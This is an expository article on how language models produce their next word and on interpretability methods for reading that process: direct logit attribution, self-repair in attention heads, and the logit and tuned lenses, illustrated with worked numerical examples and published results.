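# Reading the features behind a language model's next word from its internal activations

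## How a language model arrives at its next word

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Systems such as Claude, GPT and Llama write by computing these probabilities, picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To get from the text to the probabilities, the program computes millions of intermediate numbers, called its internal activations, which anyone with access to the running model can record before the word appears. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent, has produced many methods for describing what lies behind a predicted word. The methods differ in what they take "behind" to mean, but all of them start from the same computation.

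*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example. The top prediction for the next word is "8". To predict this, a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### From text to probabilities

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often with a space attached. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, so the spider prompt is about eleven tokens long. Other languages usually need more tokens per word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German title by Einstein whose 12 words take up 27 tokens. Words that split into several tokens are a problem for any method that reads out one token at a time. Each token occupies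 a position in the text, and the model keeps separate activations for each position.

A language model begins by looking up each token of the prompt in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are a type of network called a transformer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 16,384 numbers per vector, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and 126 layers stacked on top of the embedding, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on transformers. At this first stage, the vector for "webs" is the same whether the sentence is about spiders or the internet. To represent word order, some models add a vector for the position to each embedding, and others build the distance between tokens into the attention step described below.

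The layers then turn this context-free vector into a prediction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the description of this process that most later work has adopted. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer never replaces it. The layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After any number of layers, the stream at a position is therefore a plain sum:

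residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The stream is a channel that does no computing of its own. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which components in different layers and positions affect one another. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The stream's vector has the same number of entries at every layer, which is why one can treat the vector at a middle layer as an early version of the final one.

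Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel, 128 per layer in Llama 3.1 405B. At position i, a head computes a vector called a query, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key and a value, all by multiplying the residual stream at those positions by learned matrices. The match between query and key decides how much weight position j receives:

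weightᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights summing to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the total by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at position i. So a head at "is" that puts most of its weight on "webs" copies over some of what the stream at "webs" contains. By the middle layers that can be a good deal more than the identity of the word, since earlier heads may already have carried "animal" and "spins" there.

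The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output as a sum over neurons, each contributing a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. On this view, a neuron's input weights act as a pattern detector, and the neuron adds its output vector when the pattern appears. The step from web-spinning to spiders, or from spiders to eight, may happen in neurons of this kind, but the equation doesn't guarantee it.

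Before each attention and MLP step, and once more after the last layer, the model normalizes the vector. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the subtraction. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so how much one component contributes to the final result depends on what all the others have added. Ferrando and colleagues note that the operation becomes linear if one treats the divisor as a constant.

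What remains is to get from the final vector to a word. The unembedding matrix holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of the final normalized vector with that direction is the token's score, or logit. A softmax over the whole vocabulary then turns logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The tokens' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. If the logit of "8" is 2 higher than that of "6", then "8" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "6", regardless of the logits of the other 128,000 tokens. A component that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change this ratio, although it may make the model more likely to answer with a number.

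### The order of events during generation

A model that is writing goes through these computations in a fixed order, and the order determines what anyone can read and when.

1. The model runs the entire prompt through its layers, all eleven positions in parallel. At every layer it stores the keys and values in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache.
2. At the last position, "is", the final vector yields logits and then probabilities. Every activation that bears on the coming word now exists, and the word does not. This is the moment for a readout, which is any human-readable result computed from an activation, such as a ranked list of tokens.
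3. A sampling routine outside the network picks a token. It may take the most probable one, or draw at random from the k most probable, or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold.
4. The chosen token, say "8", joins the text as position twelve. The model computes activations for this position only, and its heads use the stored keys and values for the eleven earlier ones.
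5. The final vector at "8" yields probabilities for whatever follows "8", and the loop repeats from the sampling step.

The activations at a position begin as a representation of the token just read and end as a prediction of the next one. Finding out why the model produced "8" means looking at the activations at "is" and the positions before it, because at "8" the model is already predicting the token after.

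The next word also depends on a random draw. If the sampler had picked "eight", every activation up to that point would have been the same. We can learn about the probabilities from a readout of the network, but no readout can explain why the sampler picked one word over another.

*Week 1*, a page from Northeastern University's course on interpretability, arranges all these activations in a grid of positions by layers. For the spider prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, the grid has 11 × 126 = 1,386 cells, each holding 16,384 numbers. That is about 22.7 million numbers before the model produces a word, not counting the neurons. The last position is the obvious place to start because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only that position has access to the whole context, so a computation that needs all of it has to finish there. Intermediate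 results may well be at earlier positions, such as "webs".

Information in this grid moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A head in layer 30 at "is" can use what the first 29 layers wrote at "webs", but not what layer 90 wrote there, even though in ordinary generation that result may already be in memory. Results from high layers can reach the low layers again only through the sampled token.

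Information cannot move from later tokens to earlier ones. The model processes a prompt in parallel, so without a mask it could compare each token with the ones after it. The mask sets the score for position i attending to position j to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i, and the softmax turns that score into a weight of exactly zero. Attention is the only step that mixes positions, so if the activations at and before position i depend only on the tokens up to i in one layer, the same holds in the next layer, and so on to the top. A readout at "is" therefore cannot depend on later text.

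Researchers seldom need to record a model's activations while it is writing. They can run the finished text through the model in a single parallel pass and recover the activations that were present at each position when the model wrote it, apart from rounding errors. This requires the same weights, the same preceding text, including any hidden instructions, and the same division into tokens. If someone altered activations during the original run, the rerun has to repeat the alteration. When a person wrote the text, the activations bear on the model's prediction rather than the writer's choice, and the model may have given almost no probability to the word that the writer chose.

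The mask also rules out one possible objection to claims of foresight. If a readout at one position contains a word that appears in the text only ten tokens later, the word cannot have leaked back from the later text, even if the researcher made the readout after the text was complete. But a researcher who knows how the sentence ends can still be misled by hindsight, because a search through more than a thousand cells has a fair chance of turning up a coincidental match.

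### What researchers mean by a feature

The 16,384 numbers in a cell mean little one by one. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. No single coordinate of the stream is special, then, and interpretability researchers look for directions instead. A feature, in the basic sense, is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or function. If v is the direction for "spider" and h is the activation in some cell, the dot product v · h measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of v to h turns it up. On the usual picture each activation is approximately a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large stock:

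h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

with nearly all of the strengths a equal to zero. The stock can be larger than the number of dimensions, provided that the directions overlap only a little and few are active together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

Neurons are a partial exception to the point about coordinates. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to mean something on its own, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. But a neuron can still respond to several unrelated concepts.

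People use the word "feature" loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to mixing two senses of the word. A feature can be either something inside the model, a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Ferrando and colleagues use the second sense. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a narrow version of the first, in which a feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to break activations into parts. As that paper's title illustrates, a unit's label may not match what activates the unit.

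Some of the looseness in the term "feature" reflects real disagreement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the term applied to neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes this to an open dispute over the right level of analysis. Even defining a feature as a single direction may be too simple. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define features that need several dimensions and cannot be broken down into independent smaller ones. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leaves the shape of a feature open but requires the structure to predict the presence of the concept and to be causally relevant to it. A direction that is active whenever spiders come up meets the first requirement, but testing the second takes an experiment that changes the direction.

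### Three questions about one word

At "is", before the model has produced the "8", the softmax gives the exact probabilities for the next token. A middle layer has no equivalent output, so a method has to construct a prediction, for example by treating the layer's unfinished vector as if it were final, or by estimating which words such a vector tends to lead to.

One can also ask what pushes the model to say "8". The answer is a list of components or features with the amount each contributes, and none of them has to correspond to a concept. For example, Elhage and colleagues describe the path that runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any layer. This path can encode only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack", so it changes the score without involving any intermediate idea.

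Finally, a model can represent a concept without saying it. In this prompt the concept is "spider", which the readouts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show at intermediate layers. Here the unspoken concept also influences the output, since the answer became "6" when the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. However, a concept that the model represents need not help produce the next word. The same researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on the wall. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the readout across a range of layers. In the last few layers the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word that the model was copying, so it would have been wrong to treat "orange" as a forecast of the next token.

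## How much each part of the model adds to a word's score

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into the amounts that the components of the model add to it. A component can be the token embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer or something smaller. For the spider prompt, the method gives one number per component, and these numbers add up to the logit of "8". It needs one ordinary run of the model and no training, and it uses only the last position, "is".

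### Deriving the split

The final residual stream h is the sum of the embedding and everything that the heads and MLP layers have added at that position. Call these terms c₁, c₂ and so on. Before the unembedding, the model divides h by the normalization scale s and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If uₜ is the unembedding direction of token t with those factors already multiplied in, the logit is

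logitₜ = (h · uₜ) / s = (c₁ · uₜ) / s + (c₂ · uₜ) / s + …

Each term on the right is one component's direct logit attribution, also called its direct effect. In models with LayerNorm, subtracting the mean is linear, so it can also be folded into uₜ. The learned offset adds a constant that belongs to no component.

The scale s needs more care because it depends on all of h. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold s fixed at its value from the run they are analyzing. The terms then add up to the logit the model computed. They don't show what the logit would have been without one of the components, since removing it would also have changed s.

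A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so one can split its term further by position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this split to measure how much each group of source tokens contributes through a given head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to compare two sources of input text. One can similarly split an MLP layer's term by neuron or by learned feature.

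### Why researchers compare two tokens

A single logit is hard to interpret, since only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. One remedy is to subtract the average logit first, as McGrath and colleagues do. The other is to ask why the model prefers one token to a specific alternative. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the algebra. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant C, which depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary. In a difference between two tokens, C cancels:

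log P("8") − log P("6") = h · (u₈ − u₆) / s

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "8" to that of "6". Unlike the probability of "8" alone, it is exactly linear in the normalized vector. The right side is the difference between the two logits, called the margin, which splits among components just as a logit does.

To see what the margin adds, suppose a model has three components and a two-dimensional residual stream, with the scale set to 1. The unembedding directions are (1, 1) for "8" and (1, −1) for "6", so the margin direction is (0, 2).

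| Component | Output | Adds to "8" | Adds to "6" | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| c | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Component a supplies a third of the logit of "8" but doesn't affect the margin between "8" and "6", because it raises both equally. Component c adds nothing to the logit of "8" but reduces the margin by raising "6". If c's output were missing and nothing else changed, "8" would be e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "6", instead of 7.4 times.

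The drawback is that the result depends on which alternative we choose. If we had compared "8" with "eight", the same three outputs would have received different shares, and a component that raises the score of the number eight over all other numbers might have received none.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known early use of these ideas is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The paper tests the model on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name.

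To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output, only along its direct route to the logits, with the output that head had produced for a sentence with three unrelated names. The other heads kept their original outputs. The direct route included later MLP layers, so this method is slightly broader than direct logit attribution. Replacing the output of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the margin considerably. Doing the same to either of two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, raised the margin, so those heads must have been lowering it in the normal run.

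Wang and colleagues next used direct logit attribution to find out what these heads write. They took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding directions of the two names. They left out the normalization scale here, after finding that including it was complicated and gave similar results. The more strongly one of the three heads attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They also computed what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. For the three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called the three heads "name movers" and the two that write against the name they attend to "negative name movers".

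Researchers still use the method to get a quick reading of what a head writes, which they then check by intervening. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Based on the attributions, one head appeared to lower the scores of digits already present in its group of columns. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the measured suppression differed by 1.43 logits in the targeted cells and by −0.17 in the control.

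### Components that act only through others

The three name movers would copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if they attended to it. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 keep their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues named these S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject, John. At the last position, they write information about which name occurs twice and where. The name movers' queries use this information, which reduces their attention to "John". When Wang and colleagues patched only the path from the S-inhibition heads to those queries, the margin fell substantially. But the only heads with important direct paths to the logits were in the final layers, so looking only at direct effects would miss the heads that determine which name the model chooses.

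Components at earlier positions aren't in the sum for the last position, so their direct effect is exactly zero. For example, if a model works out "spider" at "webs" and a later head carries the result to "is", that head may have a direct effect, but the components that identified the animal have none. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Disrupting the early layers had large effects on the output, although these layers had almost no direct effect.

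A share of zero means that a component wrote nothing along the chosen direction at the last position, though it may still have affected the score through later components. Some methods try to count these indirect effects too. *DePass* (2025), for instance, divides the hidden states into parts and carries each part through the later layers, so that the final shares still add up to the logit.

### Components that erase what others wrote

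A large share can be as misleading as a zero. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components clear space in the residual stream by cancelling what earlier ones put there, and Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear instance in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. They followed the output of one first-layer head, L0H2, up through the model. At each stage they measured how much of it the residual stream still contained:

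remaining share = (stream · output) / |output|²

The share of L0H2's output still present ranges from 1, when all of it remains, to 0, when none does. It stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell almost to 0 at the attention step of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of L0H2's output. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from what they copy, and the remaining share was then 0.91 instead of 0.12.

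Direct logit attribution lists a head's output and its erasure by other heads as separate entries, as though the first head had raised a token's score and the others had lowered it. To show how far this can mislead, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding directions happened to line up with the output of head L0H2, chose four, and wrote a prompt for each. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution gives L0H2 a large share of the preference for "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed L0H2 300 random passages of unrelated text instead, its share hardly changed, so the head writes in the direction of "bottom" regardless of the prompt. The same substitution strongly changed the shares of other heads that had scored high on these prompts, as one would expect if they were using the context.

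This example covers only one head in a very small model, on prompts designed to expose the problem, but it shows that a component can add a lot to a word's score without using the prompt to choose the word. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing shares across prompts with different answers, which takes little work and would have revealed the problem with L0H2.

In the numerical example, b adds 4 and c adds −2. If c is partly erasing b, together they add 2, and crediting b with 4 overstates its effect. If c is responding to another clue in the text that favors "6", 4 is a fair figure for b. The attribution is the same either way, so only an experiment can distinguish the two cases.

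Opposing contributions are common, and how one treats them changes the count of components a prediction depends on. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) computed the signed contribution of each neuron and each attention-head channel to the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against the token totaled a median of seven times the net amount in its favor. Counting by absolute size, Oskin found that a prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components. When contributions are measured against the net amount, the count drops to dozens, and in the model studied most closely, 53 components account for 90 percent of a prediction.

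Some of that drop is arithmetic. In this model the opposing contributions are twenty times the net, so the supporting ones are about twenty-one times the net, and 90 percent of the net is only about 4 percent of all the support. Oskin has better evidence for a small core from an intervention in which keeping just eight components at the last position, and setting every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, left the predicted token unchanged. Keeping eight components chosen at random never did this in 115 predictions. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contribution to maintaining the residual stream rather than to a rival prediction.

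### Self-repair

Removing the component and measuring how far the score falls may not settle such doubts, because later components can depend on the one removed. In the example, if the other components stayed the same, removing b would lower the margin by 4, from 2 to −2, and change the answer to "6". But c may be in a later layer and depend on b. Suppose removing b changes c's output from (1, −1) to (1, ½).

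| | a | b | c | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| b removed, c as before | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| b removed, c responds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The margin falls by 1 instead of 4, and the model still answers "8". Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed component's direct effect. For this margin, that is −1 − (−4) = 3.

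Wang and colleagues saw self-repair when they disabled all three name movers at once and the margin dropped by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, were now writing the name. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in their Chinchilla model, which DeepMind had trained without dropout.

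For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they computed every layer's direct effect on the top token's logit. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. Because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers, they expected the logit to fall by at least the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. They traced the difference to two responses. A later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. Component c in the example does both, since its contribution rises from −2 to 0 and then to 1. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

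Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. Self-repair turned up in every model family they tried, but it was erratic. For the same head it could be close to nothing on one token and more than the original loss on another. Part of it had a mundane cause. A head that promotes the likely token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream's vector shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains:

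change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Here s and s′ are the scales before and after the removal. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes s/s′ equal to 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They traced another part of the compensation to a few neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and stopped when the head was removed. They doubted that any single explanation would account for all of the compensation.

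Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. They took the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict and, instead of deleting them, moved their activations in steps from the value for a true statement toward the value for a matching false one, and the reverse. The contributions of downstream components mostly changed along a straight line. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. In 52 of the 68, the change counteracted the neurons. On this account, c opposes b all along, in proportion to b's strength, and removing b ends that opposition. With half of b gone, c's share would be −0.5, midway between −2 and 1. If c were an emergency backup, its share would stay at −2 until b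 dropped below some threshold.

The straight lines are good evidence against the emergency reading, but only for one task at one position. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers selected components whose output weights favor or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent because they replaced whole heads, whereas shifting a neuron to the value it has on a similar statement need not shorten the stream's vector.

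Because of self-repair, there are two defensible numbers for b's contribution. b added 4 to the margin directly, but removing it would lower the margin by only 1. The first number describes this run of the model, while the second compares it with a run in which the model is in a state that no prompt may ever produce. I expect most readers who want to know what lies behind a predicted word to want the first number, but anyone who hopes to change the prediction by disabling b needs the second.

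Activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, has the same difficulty. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual patching score mixes a component's own effect with a term for how that effect depends on the state of all the other components. For the backup name movers this term is negative, which makes them look unimportant. This dependence also means that patching more heads can have a smaller effect. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the margin between the names by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

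Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backup heads by removing each head once with the name movers in place and once without them, then ranking heads by how much the effect of removal grows when the name movers are gone. In their version of the test, removing the three name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Their ranking placed a backup above an ordinary head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed on the intact model alone.

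Gong and colleagues describe these backup heads as dormant, which seems to conflict with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that they constantly oppose the name movers. Both could be right if a head's support for the name happens to cancel its opposition to the name movers. Such a head would add nothing to the name's score in the intact model, but its support would show once the name movers were removed.

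Direct logit attribution can also find these heads if it is computed both before and after the removal. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the margin scored 97 percent on the same test. That score is somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues originally chose the eight backups by their direct influence on the margin after the name movers were disabled. The method also requires knowing in advance which two names to compare, whereas the ranking by Gong and colleagues uses the whole output distribution. In eight other models, adding the heads selected by Gong and colleagues' ranking to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding the same number at random.

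## What the model would say if it stopped at an earlier layer

A model builds up a word's score layer by layer, so we can stop the sum partway and see which word has the highest score. A layer's latent prediction is the probability distribution over the next token that we get by converting the residual stream after that layer into scores. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as the choice the model would make if it stopped at that layer. The model itself never computes this distribution, so a latent prediction depends partly on how we decode the layer.

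### The logit lens

The simplest way to decode a layer is to skip all the layers after it. The method comes from a blog post about GPT-2 by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, and applies the model's own final step to an earlier vector:

logit lens(hₗ) = U · norm(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the final normalization, and U is the unembedding matrix. The same formula follows from writing the final vector as hₗ plus everything the later layers add, then setting those additions to zero.

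Suppose components a, b and c from the earlier numerical example sit in three successive layers, with the normalization scale still fixed at 1. The last column is based only on the tokens "8" and "6".

| Components added so far | Stream | Logit of "8" | Logit of "6" | Margin | Probability of "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| a, b | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 98% |
| a, b, c | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

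Stopping one layer early would have increased this model's margin for "8" over "6". The order of the layers also affects the intermediate readings. If c had written the same output before b, the margin would have been 0, then −2, then 2, and the lens would have shown "6" ahead at the middle step.

A real logit lens also recomputes the normalization scale at each layer, whereas direct logit attribution uses the final scale throughout. The change from one readout to the next therefore doesn't exactly equal the layer's direct contribution. With RMSNorm, the margins in the table would be 0, 2.5 and 1.3.

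In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the first layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and later ones gave better guesses. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" and then the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and later a comma, though the text continued with "billion". The model's final top token was usually already near the top by the middle layers.

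The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will produce readable output. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, which tends to keep the coordinates the same unless training rewards a change. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favors several small changes over one big one. For example, two changes of size 1 add 2 to the penalty, while a single change of size 2 adds 4.

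### Where the logit lens fails

In some models these tendencies are too weak for the logit lens to work well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the lens to BLOOM and OPT-125M in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the one the model had just read. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, even a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer gave no sensible predictions before layer 21.

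The lens can also favor certain words regardless of the prompt. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. They compared the two averages using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens of p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. A bias as large as GPT-Neo-2.7B's makes it hard to treat successive readouts as a belief that changes with the evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of the next change without seeing the prompt.

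### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct two faults. The later layers' additions don't average out to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the unembedding relies on. A learned vector bₗ puts it back. The model may also represent the same thing in different directions at different layers, so a learned matrix Aₗ translates the layer's vector into the coordinates of the last one:

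tuned lens(hₗ) = U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ separately for each layer to minimize

average of KL(model's final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution at layer l)

Each layer's lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution, not the word that came next in the text. If the model ends up giving "6" a probability of 70 percent, training pushes every layer's lens toward that figure, even if the text continues with "8". A lens trained on the true next words could learn to predict things the model itself never computes. But training on the final distribution rewards a lens for going straight to the final answer, which makes it a poor tool for finding intermediate steps that the model doesn't output, such as the spider.

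On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

A lens might succeed by using patterns that the model ignores. The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this general criticism of both lenses, since the model may not use a token that a lens can decode. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most affected the lens and erasing each one in the model. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but not to the model. This shows that the lens and the model rely on the same directions overall, but not that any particular word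 in a readout affects the output.

The sequence of latent predictions can also be used to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. On Pythia 12B, detection was nearly perfect for five of nine tasks. However, a simpler detector that used the activations of one middle layer, without a lens, did at least as well on all but one task.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The figures are the percentage of tokens for which each lens ranked the right word first.

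| Readout taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens ranked the right word first at one or more stages for 47 percent of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39 percent. So for at least 8 percent of tokens, the right word ranked first at an earlier stage but not at the last layer. Some of these early matches will be due to chance, since each token gets thirteen readouts.

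The choice of lens also affects the layer at which an answer seems to emerge. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes "best" with its opposite, "worst". The relevant components become readable only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with a tuned lens. A claim that an answer emerges at a certain layer therefore needs to specify the lens.

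### The argument for one gradually refined guess

Both lenses suggest that a transformer makes an early prediction and that each layer improves it. Belrose and colleagues call this iterative inference, and their argument for it has four premises.

1. Every layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the vector after any layer is something the unembedding can already turn into a prediction.
2. Training favors updates that improve this prediction. For small updates, the loss (the training measure of prediction error) is approximately

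   loss(final vector) ≈ loss(hₗ) + sum over later layers of (update · gradient)

   where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To reduce the loss, updates should point against the gradient.
3. Updates in trained models do point that way. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time at every layer.
4. Neighboring layers represent information in similar ways. Removing any single layer other than the first hardly affected how well Pythia 6.9B predicted text, and in Pythia 12B a tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too.

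If all four hold, the vector in a middle layer is an early version of the final prediction, and a lens can read it.

The first premise follows from the architecture. The second is an approximation that gets worse as updates get larger, and nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's first layer changes the readout abruptly. The evidence for the third is far better than chance, but the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. At that value, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest may prepare something for later layers instead of improving the current guess. As for the fourth, removing a layer may do little damage because other layers compensate (self-repair) rather than because the layers do similar work.

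A more basic objection is that the later layers of any deep network would predict its output better than the earlier ones, whether or not the early layers hold a guess. An image classifier might detect edges in its first layers, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Lenses trained separately on each layer would get better at predicting "person" with depth because a face is a better clue than an edge, even though nothing in the early layers is a guess about the answer.

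Using the same lens at every layer is a stricter test, because it can succeed only if the guess keeps the same form. The logit lens, which is fixed in this way, works from about the middle of GPT-2 onward but fails at most layers of BLOOM. When Belrose and colleagues applied tuned lenses from one layer of Pythia 12B to another, accuracy fell slightly between neighboring layers and tended to fall more with distance. It therefore seems plausible that the later layers of some networks refine a guess, but the evidence that the first layers contain one is weak.

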